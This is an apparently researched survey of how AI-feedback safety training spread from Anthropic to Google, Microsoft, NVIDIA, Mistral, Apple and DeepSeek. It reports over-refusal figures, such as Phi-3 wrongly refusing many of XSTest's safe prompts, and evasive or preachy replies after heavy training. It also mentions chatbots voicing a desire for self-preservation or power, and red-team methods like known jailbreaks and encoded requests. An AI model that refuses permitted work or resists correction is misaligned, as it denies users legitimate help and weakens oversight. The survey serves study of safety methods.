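The process starts with a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF only to be helpful. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack. (The researchers made up this advice.) The researchers then ask the model to identify ways in which its reply was harmful, unethical or illegal, and it writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. When they ask it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, the model advises against hacking and warns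 of legal trouble. The researchers pair this revision with the original question, as if it had been the model's first answer.

They ran this loop four times for each prompt, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones made smaller changes, some of them odd. In a conversation about shoplifting, the first revision had already replaced tips on stealing candy with a suggestion to try food banks. The fourth critique was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, presumably because the principle drawn for that round was the one about children.

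Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the hostile prompts, and a language model wrote another 140,335. Each prompt yielded four revised replies, for a total of about 730,000. Anthropic fine-tuned a pretrained model on these replies, along with the helpful model's answers to ordinary prompts to keep the new model helpful.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. For large models, skipping them and asking directly for a revision worked almost as well. Anthropic kept them because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow, but an inaccurate critique does little to explain why the revised reply was better.

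### Stage two: a model compares pairs of replies

The fine-tuned model now writes two replies to each hostile prompt, and a separate "feedback model" picks the less harmful one. In an invented example based on the wifi request, reply A is "I can't answer that," while reply B explains that using the network without permission is illegal and suggests asking the neighbor for the password. The feedback model receives the conversation, both replies and a principle from a second list of 16, such as one favoring the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The researchers read off the probabilities it assigns to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next piece of text and rescale them to add up to 1, giving, say, 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B.

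These probabilities become the training target for the reward model. If d is B's score minus A's, the loss is

−0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log σ(−d),

which is lowest when σ(d) = 0.7, or when d is about 0.85. An ordinary label, which records only that B won, would keep pushing the scores apart. The softer targets worked much better in Anthropic's experiments, probably because the feedback model's probabilities were a fairly good measure of how often it was right.

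Anthropic also tried having the feedback model reason step by step before choosing between replies. This made it more accurate on test questions, but after reasoning it nearly always gave its preferred reply a probability close to 1, and assistants trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. As a crude fix, the researchers clamped every probability to between 0.40 and 0.60, so a 0.98 became a 0.60 and the target gap between the two replies' scores shrank to about 0.41.

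Anthropic trained the reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as usual. People still judged helpfulness, and they had written the principles and many of the prompts.

### What Anthropic found

Crowdworkers compared the assistants in conversation and judged those trained on AI feedback significantly more harmless than those trained on human feedback. The first group was also less harmful at a given level of helpfulness and almost never evasive. When asked the question about prisons, for example, one assistant in this group discussed racial bias in the criminal justice system.

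The comparison somewhat favored the assistant trained with AI feedback. Anthropic told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, but it had trained the older, human-feedback assistant on judgments collected before it gave that instruction. That assistant was therefore marked down for evasiveness it had learned from its own raters. It also started reinforcement learning from a plain pretrained model, while the AI-feedback assistant had already been through stage one. The result is good evidence that the whole method worked, but weaker evidence that an AI judge is better than a human one.

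Too much training produced a different fault. The assistants became harsh with users or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to replies about terrorism and racism. Anthropic rewrote some principles to discourage this, including one against replies that were "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". The researchers thought the behavior improved but didn't measure the change. With human labels, the same correction would have required new instructions and another round of data collection.

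### Google's comparison of human and AI feedback

Google's researchers thought Anthropic had left open the important question of whether AI feedback alone was as good as human feedback. Anthropic's results couldn't answer it because the company had mixed human and AI judgments and added the self-correction stage. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, first posted in September 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained otherwise similar models on each kind of feedback and compared the results.

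The researchers used three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in conversation, and giving harmless ones. OpenAI had published human comparisons for the first task, and Anthropic's public dataset covered the other two. The researchers kept the pairs of texts but replaced the human labels with labels from PaLM 2 Large, the biggest model in a family that Google had released that year. They were training PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

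The labeler's prompt has up to four parts: an instruction, perhaps a few worked examples, the text with its two candidate replies, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". For helpfulness, the instruction is little more than to choose the most helpful and honest response. For harmlessness, the researchers ask the labeler for the more harmful response, as Anthropic had asked its crowdworkers. They then compare the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token, much as Anthropic did with "A" and "B".

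The order of the two summaries affected the labeler's choice. When the researchers swapped them, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times, reversing its preference, in 18 percent of cases, compared with 56 percent for the Extra-Small model. To reduce this bias, the researchers prompted the labeler twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. If the labeler gives a summary a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the target is 0.7. The reward model trains on this target with the same kind of loss as before.

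With its best prompt, the large labeler agreed with human raters on 78 percent of the summary pairs. People agree with one another on such pairs 73 to 77 percent of the time. The labeler's figure is slightly inflated because the researchers kept only pairs on which the human rater was confident. Agreement was lower for conversation, at 69 percent for helpfulness and 72 percent for harmlessness.

Human evaluators then judged the trained models. The baseline here is the same small model before reinforcement learning:

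| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% |

The two methods performed about equally well. Both produced longer summaries than the baseline, and people tend to prefer longer summaries, so the figures adjusted for length are a better measure of how much each method helped. The adjustment made little difference for conversation.

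For harmlessness, evaluators rated each reply separately. They judged 64 percent of the baseline's replies harmless, 76 percent with human feedback and 88 percent with AI feedback. This result, the most striking in the paper, may reflect the human labels as much as the AI ones. The human labels came from Anthropic's harmlessness data, in which Chehbouni and colleagues found that the preferred reply was often harmful itself. The reward model trained on human labels predicted other human judgments from the same dataset slightly better than the one trained on AI labels, 72 percent to 70, but still produced the more harmful model. Evasive replies also count as harmless under this measure, although Anthropic had set out to reduce evasiveness.

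### Smaller labelers, and no reward model

Lee and colleagues also tried a labeler the same size as the model in training, since it is not very surprising that a small model can improve with feedback from a large one. The same-size labeler agreed with human raters on only 63 percent of summary pairs, but evaluators still preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 68 percent of the time. This was not significantly less than the 71 percent with the large labeler.

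The researchers then removed the reward model, which avoids its becoming less reliable as training goes on. In this direct variant, the labeler scores each new reply from 1 to 10 during training. The reply's score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the labeler gives each one. If the labeler gives a 7 a probability of 0.5, an 8 a probability of 0.3 and a 9 a probability of 0.2, the reply gets 3.5 + 2.4 + 1.8, or 7.7, which the researchers rescale to between −1 and 1.

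Evaluators preferred the direct variant's summaries to the baseline's 74 percent of the time, and to those from the same-size version with a reward model 60 percent of the time. In helpful conversation it beat the baseline 66 percent of the time, even though the labeler and the model it was training started as the same model. But the labeler has to run for every reply during reinforcement learning, instead of once for each pair beforehand, so the researchers used the Extra-Small labeler to keep the computation manageable.

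### From a safety method to a cheaper one

Lee and colleagues credit Anthropic with introducing reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and they used its data for two of their three tasks. Instead of a constitution, they gave their AI labeler a sentence or a page of rating instructions, like those a company would give a human annotator. They also skipped the stage in which the model criticizes and revises replies. They used AI labels for helpfulness too, whereas Anthropic had kept human labels for it and left replacing them to future work.

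The purpose had also changed. The Google paper addresses the expense and difficulty of collecting good human labels in large numbers. Harmlessness is one of its three tasks, and the researchers did not test the same-size labeler or the direct variant on it. They estimated that an AI label cost about 6 cents, at OpenAI's public prices for GPT-4, and a human label about 67 cents, at the rates of Google's own annotation service. For the 92,000 comparisons in OpenAI's summary dataset, that is roughly $5,500 for AI labels and $62,000 for human ones.

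The estimate omits the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI labeler. It also probably understates what a chatbot developer could save. The Latent Space estimate of Meta's bill for Llama 2 works out to $4 to $7 per comparison. But some of that money paid annotators to write prompts, which an AI labeler doesn't do.

This reframing made the method interesting to people with no particular concern about safety. A team working on summaries has little use for a list of principles about toxicity, but any team that pays for annotation would like to cut that cost by 90 percent. It helped that the reframing changed only the emphasis. Anthropic had already listed faster iteration among its reasons, and the safety and budget arguments both rest on the claim that people can't label everything.

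### Gemini's "constitutions"

For Gemini, Google used the part of Anthropic's method that its own researchers had previously skipped. It gave a language model the harmful prompts it had collected, along with variants of its content policies as "constitutions". The model used these constitutions to revise replies and choose among several candidates, and Google used the results as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The constitution varied with the type of prompt. For a question about an election, for instance, it encouraged a neutral point of view.

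Google's description is only a few sentences long, but it is enough to compare the two recipes:

| | Constitutional AI | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the principles | Two lists of 16, written for the research | Variants of Google's content policies |
| Principle used for a prompt | Drawn at random | Matched to the type of harm |
| Safe replies for fine-tuning | Revised by a model | Some from people, some revised or chosen by a model |
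| Use of the model's choices between replies | To train a reward model | To select fine-tuning examples |
| Safety comparisons for reinforcement learning | From a model | From people |

"Loosely inspired" is a fair description of how Gemini's method relates to Anthropic's. Both put a company's intentions into words and rely on a language model to apply them, but Gemini's constitutions affected only the examples it imitated. If the language model misapplied a policy, human raters had a chance to correct the result at the next stage, whereas in Anthropic's version a similar error could have influenced both stages of training.

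Anthropic's researchers had chosen their principles in what they called a "fairly ad hoc" way and thought that a wider group of people should rewrite them. Google already had policies and staff to maintain them, so it used the method more as a quick way to turn those policies into training data than as an experiment in governing a model by principles.

Speed was an advantage. Google wrote that users' harmful prompts change constantly, and that it is hard both to respond quickly to a new pattern and to make the response work on similar prompts. Google found it worthwhile to have models reason from the safety policies instead of learning from one harmful example at a time. It gave no figures for how much this helped and did not report results for a Gemini model trained without the constitutions.

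### Biased graders and broad principles

The most common worry about AI feedback is that the labeler's biases end up in the model it trains. Lee and colleagues themselves warn that reinforcement learning could amplify such biases. For medicine, law and employment, they recommend treating trained human experts who follow strict policies as the gold standard.

Human labelers are also biased. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, preferred evasive answers. But AI labels are easy to test for bias. A researcher can swap the order of the two replies in thousands of pairs overnight, see whether the labeler favors whichever comes first, and correct for it.

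Averaging over both orders removes most of the position bias, but it is less effective against a bias that follows the content. A labeler that rates replies in formal English as more trustworthy will do so in either order. Different people's mistakes also partly cancel out over many comparisons, while a single model may repeat the same mistake in all of them. Anthropic's use of 16 principles made its reward model more robust, but the same model still interpreted every one. Checking a sample of AI labels against careful human ones seems the least a developer should do, and it would cost little compared with what the AI labels save.

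Broad principles are a separate problem because they leave discretion to the grader. OpenAI's researchers had made this objection, and Anthropic's own list supports it. Under one principle, the model chooses the reply most like something Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi might say, and under another, it watches for encouragement of illegal activity. Both men went to jail for deliberately breaking laws. If a user asks for help planning an unlawful sit-in, the label could depend on which principle the model happened to draw.

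Anthropic argues for broad principles because nobody can write a rule for every kind of bad behavior in advance. Its *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) reports that written principles effectively stopped chatbots from expressing a desire for power or self-preservation, which human feedback might miss. This result led the researchers to test a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", which gives a grader very wide discretion.

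A broad principle is useful when a model does something its developer never thought of, but much less useful when the developer knows what it wants, such as neutrality about elections, and needs the grader to apply that consistently. Google's practice of matching policies to types of harm suits the second case, but someone has to write the policies and sort the prompts.

*Constitutional AI* also warns that needing less human feedback makes it easier for developers to release a model that few people have ever observed closely. This warning became more relevant with later enthusiasm for cheap labels. The paper also points to a benefit, which is that fewer people would have to spend their days provoking a chatbot into abuse. This is a real benefit to the workers, but it doesn't reduce the risk. A developer can avoid the problem by using some of the money it saves on labels to pay people to test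 the finished model.

### Who carried the method into Google

Google's researchers could have learned about AI feedback from Anthropic's paper and public dataset alone. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* lists 11 authors, eight affiliated with Google DeepMind and three with Google. The affiliations don't show which teams they were on, but the paper doesn't present the work as a safety team's project, and its argument is about cost and scale.

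There was also some personal contact between the companies. Maja Trębacz, who worked on both Sparrow and Gemini, commented on a draft of *Constitutional AI*, so she knew about the method before it was published. There is no sign that she worked on this part of Gemini.

Google's safety staff most likely put the method into Gemini. Preethi Lahoti, a core contributor to Gemini who researches responsible AI, announced the model's release on her website in December 2023 and pointed readers to "our safety instruction tuning efforts". She lists Jilin Chen, who led safety for Gemini, among her mentors. Google called the stage that included the constitutions instruction tuning, so her announcement is fairly direct evidence, though she doesn't mention the constitutions.

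The Google researchers who had studied AI feedback may have helped. At least two of them, Johan Ferret and Colton Bishop, are in Gemini's credits, as are at least ten of the 11 people whom Lee and colleagues thank for building their reinforcement learning software. But the credits are long, so being listed is weak evidence that someone worked on this method, and Google's description of the constitutions cites Anthropic's paper, not its own researchers' work. The recipe is also closer to Anthropic's first stage than to anything in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Google seems to have adopted AI feedback twice, once in research to save money and once in a product to make it safer.

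### AI feedback in 2025 and 2026

By April 2026, Liu and colleagues were listing AI feedback among the recent extensions of RLHF, alongside rewards that a program can verify. The rubric rewards that spread in 2025 combine elements of both companies' work. A language model can score each new reply during reinforcement learning, as in Google's direct variant, and it follows written criteria, as in Anthropic's method. In tests by Gunjal and colleagues, checklists did better than a single rating of the kind Google's labeler gave. Developers such as DeepSeek now use rubrics for general tasks, with criteria that can cover anything a developer wants from a reply, whether or not it relates to harm.

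## Adoption by other developers in 2023 and 2024

The companies covered so far could all afford reinforcement learning specialists. In May 2023, researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler method that an engineer could run without such specialists. The French company Mistral AI used DPO in a released model by December, and NVIDIA, Microsoft and Apple used it in 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept reinforcement learning for its V3 model and borrowed from Constitutional AI. Most of these companies wanted a better assistant in general, and only Microsoft published a paper devoted to safety training.

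### Preference training without reinforcement learning

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result about the last step of RLHF. If a developer maximizes the reward minus the KL penalty, the best possible model gives each reply a probability proportional to

π_SFT(y | x) × exp[r(x, y)/β].

Anyone who knows the reward can therefore, in principle, work out the ideal model. The Stanford researchers ran the calculation backward, asking what reward a given model would be ideal for:

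r(x, y) = β log [π_new(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term is very expensive to compute because it involves a sum over every possible reply. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two replies to the same prompt, so the term cancels. Putting what remains into the usual reward model loss gives

loss = −log σ(β log [π_new(chosen) / π_SFT(chosen)] − β log [π_new(rejected) / π_SFT(rejected)]).

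Before training, the two versions of the model are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. If training makes the chosen reply 148 times as likely as it was and the rejected one 1/148 as likely, the logarithms become about 5 and −5. Their difference is 10, and multiplying by a β of 0.1 gives 1. The loss falls to −log σ(1), or 0.31, the same as for a reward model that scores the chosen reply 1 point higher than the rejected one. A 300-token reply becomes 148 times as likely if each token becomes only about 1.7 percent more likely.

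PPO usually requires a reward model and a "critic" model as well as the model in training and a frozen copy of its starting point. The developer also has to generate new replies throughout training. DPO needs only the model, the frozen copy and a file of comparisons, so it is much closer to supervised fine-tuning, which most developers already knew how to do. DPO can also save developers work such as removing biases from the reward model and subtracting a baseline from the reward to keep PPO stable, both of which *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) describes for a Chinese family of chat models.

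DPO also made public data easier to use. Rafailov and colleagues recommend that developers who download comparisons of another model's replies first fine-tune on the preferred replies, so that the starting model resembles the one that wrote them. They mention safety only in passing and mainly argue that DPO is simpler than PPO and, in tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, works at least as well.

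Larger models exposed some problems with DPO. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) found that DPO often made both the chosen and rejected replies less likely, which the loss allows because it depends only on the gap between them. DPO also keeps widening the gap even when the rejected reply is nearly as good. NVIDIA therefore wrote a variant whose target is the gap between a reward model's scores for the two replies, so replies of similar quality get a small target.

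On a strict test of following instructions, NVIDIA's model scored 61.4 percent before DPO, 61.7 percent after it and 78.2 percent after one round of the variant, which brought back the reward model that DPO was supposed to make unnecessary. NVIDIA also used nearly twice as much data for the variant, so the algorithm may not account for the whole gain.

### Methods, citations and aims

Microsoft described its safety work in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024). *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and *Mixtral of Experts* (by Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues), all from 2024, cover their companies' models more generally.

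| Developer and model | Training after SFT | Work cited for it | Main stated aim | Credited group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | DPO | Rafailov and colleagues | Following instructions | 26 authors, without teams |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron-4 340B | DPO, then three rounds of its own variant | OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, Bai and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues | Following instructions, conversation, problem solving | Alignment, foundation model and infrastructure teams |
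| Microsoft, Phi-3 | DPO | Rafailov and colleagues; Bai and colleagues for data | Safety | Generative AI model team, AI Red Team, Office of Responsible AI |
| Apple, Apple Intelligence models | Rejection sampling, DPO and its variants, reinforcement learning | InstructGPT paper, Rafailov and colleagues | General quality, within Apple's responsible AI principles | Apple |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3 | Reinforcement learning with program checks, a reward model and the model's own votes | Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, for the votes | General quality | DeepSeek |

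Mistral is the clearest case of a company adopting preference training without the safety work. Jiang and colleagues covered the training of Mixtral's chat model in one short paragraph. In its launch announcement, *Mixtral of experts* (2023), Mistral AI said it had used DPO for "careful instruction following". It warned that unless developers added a prompt to restrict the output, "the model will just follow whatever instructions are given." The company also noted that preference tuning could impose such limits, so it knew about the safety use and left it to customers. Mixtral still ranked above Meta's more cautious Llama 2-Chat on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies.

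At NVIDIA, "alignment" covered nearly everything that makes a chat model useful, including code and mathematics. Its reward model scored replies for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but had no separate score for harmlessness. The alignment team still worked on safety. Two NVIDIA safety-testing tools had first authors on the team, and the team kept potentially unsafe prompts in the preference data so that the model could learn to tell safe replies from unsafe ones.

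Apple asked annotators to grade each reply for harmlessness, truthfulness, conciseness and how well it followed instructions, and used the grades to improve its reward model. It also recorded how strongly annotators preferred a reply, as Meta had for Llama 2, but found that its own loss function worked better than Meta's margin-based one. Apple also valued preference training for improving skills such as mathematics and writing. Methods that learn from bad replies as well as good ones, including DPO, were better for mathematics, while rejection sampling was better for writing.

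### Microsoft trains Phi-3 to refuse

Microsoft used what it called a "break-fix" cycle for the safety training of its Phi-3 models, released in April 2024. The developers trained a model on safety data, ran benchmarks, and gave promising versions to the company's AI Red Team, which tried to make them produce harmful content. The developers then created new training data to address the failures and repeated the process.

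For Phi-3's initial safety data, Microsoft used two public sets of human safety preferences, Anthropic's comparisons and BeaverTails. It improved them partly by having GPT-4 write new replies. GPT-4's replies reflect the rules OpenAI trained it to follow, so they probably carried some of OpenAI's safety training into Phi-3, and Microsoft could pick up a rival's policy on refusals without seeing it.

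The red team worked independently of the people doing the safety training. It took its harm categories from Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard instead of the public datasets, which made it more likely to find problems the data had missed. Some testers played ordinary users asking directly for harmful content, while others used known jailbreaks or disguised their requests with simple codes. GPT-4 conducted some of the longer hostile conversations.

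After several rounds, harmful replies to the red team's prompts fell by 75 percent on average. As with Llama 2, some of the gain may be specific to attacks the testers had already tried. Microsoft also ran XSTest, a public test with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which a nervous model might mistake for unsafe. Converted from percentages, its results were:

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused, of 200 | Safe prompts refused, of 250 |
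|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, Microsoft's earlier model | 3 | 1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 150 | 58 |
| Phi-3-small | 193 | 66 |
| Phi-3-medium | 158 | 31 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 2 |
| Google's Gemma 7B | 191 | 54 |
| Meta's Llama 3 8B | 163 | 6 |

Phi-3 refused far more unsafe requests than Phi-2, but it also refused considerably more safe ones. Microsoft wrote that Llama 3 "slightly outperforms" Phi-3-medium, which understates the difference. Llama 3 refused a few more unsafe prompts than Phi-3-medium and only a fifth as many safe ones. A likely reason is that Meta had been working on false refusals since users complained about Llama 2. A company that downloads Anthropic's comparisons gets many examples of harmful requests, but it has to learn for itself which requests it should not refuse.

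Of the 31 people listed in the credits, 17 belonged to the AI Red Team, 12 to the generative AI model team and two to the Office of Responsible AI. The red team was separate from the people who did the safety training, so the trainers were almost certainly in the model team. The model's builders therefore adopted the method, and the red team told them where it was failing.

### DeepSeek's use of Constitutional AI

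Anthropic had used AI judgments to reduce harm and human judgments for helpfulness. DeepSeek used AI judgments for open-ended questions in general, whose answers a program can't check. In December 2024, it wrote that "we employ the constitutional AI approach" for these questions, with votes by DeepSeek-V3 itself as feedback. It cited Anthropic's paper and reported that the approach significantly improved the model's results in subjective evaluations.

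Besides the votes, DeepSeek used program checks wherever it could, because they are hard to exploit. For other questions, it trained a reward model from an earlier version of V3, on preference data that included the reasoning behind each reward. The reinforcement learning algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several replies to each question and compares each reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need the critic that PPO uses. It then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If four replies earn 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the replies score 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and training favors the first and disfavors the last.

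DeepSeek did not publish a constitution or explain how it turned votes into rewards. It wrote only that "additional constitutional inputs" could steer the model in the direction those inputs describe. DeepSeek's citation of Anthropic's work is good evidence that it knew that work, but its procedure may have been closer to Google's experiments, in which a model followed ordinary rating instructions.

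DeepSeek tested V3 as a judge on a benchmark of reply pairs with known right answers. V3 averaged 87.0 percent with a single vote and 89.6 percent with a majority of six votes, a small but useful gain. If each vote had an independent 87 percent chance of being right, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time. V3 must therefore have made many of the same mistakes every time, and voting can't correct those. A later DeepSeek judging model also gained little from voting. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), its average score across several benchmarks rose from 69.9 with a single judgment to 70.6 with eight votes and 71.0 with 32.

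The evidence that self-voting improved DeepSeek-V3's replies is weaker. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo judges replies to everyday requests, V3 scored 70.0 percent and its predecessor, DeepSeek-V2.5, scored 50.5 percent. But V3 also had a better base model and new training data, and DeepSeek did not report results for a version trained without self-voting.

According to its published account of V3's post-training, DeepSeek took a technique invented to make a model harmless and used it to make V3 more pleasing. The account mentions no collection of harmful prompts, policy on refusals or red team. DeepSeek's benchmarks for the chat model cover knowledge, code, mathematics and conversation, but not whether the model refuses dangerous requests. DeepSeek may have done safety training that it did not publish.

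"Rule-based rewards", OpenAI's term for its safety rewards, also came to mean checks run by a program, like DeepSeek's. By May 2025, *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward methods, was using the term for checks on accuracy and format, and attributed their popularity to the success of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length.

### What a paper leaves out

A formula such as the DPO loss trains a model to favor the chosen replies, harmful or not, so a developer that copies it still has to decide what the model should refuse and find examples. Anthropic's public data made examples easy to get, and rival models made them easier still, as Microsoft's use of GPT-4 shows. NVIDIA started its own synthetic data with replies from Mistral's Mixtral and needed only about 20,000 human-annotated examples, compared with more than a million human comparisons for Llama 2.

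Adversarial testing was harder to copy because each new model has to be attacked separately. NVIDIA tested Nemotron with both automated tools and people. It found the model about as safe as Llama 3 70B on its own content test, but Nemotron answered some requests such as "Write me a virus" and passed fewer than 30 percent of the jailbreak tests. NVIDIA published these weaknesses with the model but had not fixed them.

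Mistral arguably left out nothing important. Its customers could add their own restrictions, and Mistral 7B, which was older and smaller than Mixtral, wrongly refused only two of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. Refusal training also did not make other companies' models especially hard to trick. In Microsoft's simulated jailbreak conversations, 16 percent of Mistral 7B's replies were harmful to some degree, compared with 11 to 12 percent for the Phi-3 models and 13 percent for Llama 3.

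But most people who ask for something harmful ask directly, and for direct requests the difference was very large. A business that put Mistral 7B behind a customer service page without reading the warnings would have had a chatbot that refused 4 percent of XSTest's unsafe requests. Leaving the restrictions to customers is a poor default unless those customers are experts.

Mistral's later models seem to have changed. When Microsoft tested Phi-3.5 in August 2024 on harmful prompts in five languages, Mistral-Nemo refused 67 to 87 percent of them, about as many as Microsoft's models did. These prompts differed from XSTest's, but the result is hard to explain unless somebody had trained Mistral-Nemo to refuse.

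In the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft's developers thank the company's AI Red Team, Office of Responsible AI and Deployment Safety Board for helping to evaluate and improve the model. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) lists content filtering and region-specific evaluations among Apple's safeguards.

DeepSeek eventually described its safety training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which reports separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used V3 to produce 66,000 preference pairs for the helpfulness model. For the safety model, it collected replies to 106,000 prompts, with each reply labeled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. It assigned each general prompt to either the helpfulness set or the safety set. This resembles Meta's tagging of risky prompts for Llama 2 and carries a similar risk if a dangerous prompt is put in the wrong set.

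## Researchers who changed employers

Some researchers who worked on these methods moved from one developer to another, so a method could spread through hiring rather than through a paper. Timing helps to separate the two routes. If a researcher who knew a method arrived before it appeared at the new company, they may have brought it. If they arrived later, the company probably got it from a paper or from someone else.

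Passing the test proves little unless the person also worked on the method, or close to it, at the old company and on something related at the new one. The test is also too lenient because it relies on publication dates, and a company usually starts using a method months before describing it. For example, someone who joined OpenAI in February 2023 arrived before the GPT-4 report came out that March, but too late to have planned GPT-4's training.

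### Moves before 2022

Researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI jointly wrote the 2017 RLHF paper on learning from human preferences, according to the notes to the podcast episode *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*. The six were Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei. By the summer of 2024, Amodei, Brown and Leike worked at Anthropic.

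Amodei and Brown were among the OpenAI staff who left to start Anthropic. OpenAI (2020) announced Amodei's departure on December 29, 2020, and said that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus more on research than on products. Commenters in *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, an online discussion, used social media posts and LinkedIn profiles to piece together a list of others who had left. Nine people on that list, counting Amodei, co-wrote Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant.

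Anthropic's founding is the clearest case of people carrying a method to a new employer. Dario Amodei had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from the beginning, and he left more than a year before OpenAI published InstructGPT. But not all nine founders were specialists in human feedback. Jack Clark had worked on policy, and Chris Olah had studied the inner workings of neural networks. Not all of the founders had worked on a safety team, but they reportedly left because they shared a concern that OpenAI was scaling up its models without enough safeguards.

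Geoffrey Irving came from a safety team at OpenAI. His slides for a 2019 talk, *Safety at OpenAI*, show the company divided into capability, safety and policy, with a group called Reflection under safety. Irving recalled in *Why I joined AISI* that he led that group. He later led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team. His publications fit this order, with OpenAI's 2019 paper on fine-tuning language models from human preferences followed by DeepMind's 2021 paper on its Gopher language model.

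In an interview with Filan (2022), *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving said that he, Christiano and Amodei had turned to language models at OpenAI because their ideas for safety involved people and machines talking problems through. He said he then "carried that forward at DeepMind doing similar work." He was at DeepMind before it published GopherCite, its question-answering system, in March 2022 and Sparrow that September. Irving very likely brought OpenAI's way of training language models on human preferences to DeepMind, given the timing, his role as a supervisor of Sparrow and his own account.

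Jan Leike had worked on human feedback at DeepMind for four years, so DeepMind knew about the method before he left. He joined OpenAI in early 2021, according to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). His move does not explain how OpenAI came to use RLHF, because OpenAI had been training language models on human preferences since 2019. He could still have brought other ideas, such as recursive reward modeling, which he had worked on at DeepMind. In this method, AI systems help people judge work that is too difficult for them to judge alone.

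Irving and Leike moved in opposite directions, each from one safety group to another. The few people who knew how to do preference training were already spread across three companies before ChatGPT made it commercially important.

### From Google and DeepMind to OpenAI

The role of hiring is harder to determine for the rule-based reward model (RBRM) that OpenAI used for GPT-4. OpenAI described the RBRM six months after DeepMind published Sparrow and cited the Sparrow paper, but former DeepMind researchers also worked on GPT-4.

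Jacob Menick was one of the researchers who changed employers. In the Sparrow paper's acknowledgments, Glaese and colleagues thank him and Vladimir Mikulik for their work on question answering with evidence, a reference to GopherCite. Menick was the first author of the GopherCite paper, and his co-authors included all four of Sparrow's lead authors (Amelia Glaese, Nat McAleese, Maja Trębacz and John Aslanides), so he may well have heard about Sparrow's rules before the public did.

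The Org's career profile of Jacob Menick lists him at DeepMind from September 2015 to May 2022 and at OpenAI from September 2022, the month the Sparrow paper appeared. He therefore joined OpenAI about six months before GPT-4's release, early enough to have brought the idea with him. He would be a strong candidate for having done so if he were credited with GPT-4's refusals, but he is not.

OpenAI credits Menick with contributions to datasets, data infrastructure and ChatML, the format that marks which parts of a conversation come from the developer, the user and the model. It does not list him among the contributors to refusals or model safety. His contribution to Sparrow had also concerned evidence rather than rules. He had worked on GopherCite, which used human preferences, so he knew how to collect judgments from raters and turn them into training data. That experience is much closer to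 his work at OpenAI than Sparrow's rules are.

Menick later led the GPT-4o mini project, according to The Org. OpenAI used Rule-Based Rewards for that model in 2024. The method is a descendant of the one used by the Sparrow team, with whom Menick had worked closely, but OpenAI had been using Rule-Based Rewards for more than a year by then.

In early 2023, The Information reported in *OpenAI's Hidden Weapon* that OpenAI had hired at least five Google AI employees in the months before it released ChatGPT. According to one unnamed person, they had been instrumental in getting the chatbot ready. Business Insider named the five as Menick, Barret Zoph, Liam Fedus, Luke Metz and Rapha Gontijo Lopes, all of whom OpenAI had acknowledged in its announcement of ChatGPT. Only Zoph and Metz had updated their LinkedIn profiles, so a search based on profiles could have missed the other three moves.

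Calling all five "Google" employees hides a useful distinction. Menick came from DeepMind and the other four from Google Brain, which had nothing to do with building Sparrow. The table adds two more researchers, Shixiang Shane Gu from Google Brain and Jack Rae from DeepMind:

| Researcher | Previous lab | Main work on GPT-4 | On model safety list | On refusals list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barret Zoph | Google Brain | Led training for reinforcement learning and alignment | Yes | Yes |
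| Luke Metz | Google Brain | Led infrastructure and the chat format | Yes | No |
| Rapha Gontijo Lopes | Google Brain | Synthetic data | Yes | No |
| Shixiang Shane Gu | Google Brain | Evaluations | Yes | No |
| Liam Fedus | Google Brain | Led the "data flywheel" | No | No |
| Jacob Menick | DeepMind | Datasets, data infrastructure and the chat format | No | No |
| Jack Rae | DeepMind | Led the running of research benchmarks | No | No |

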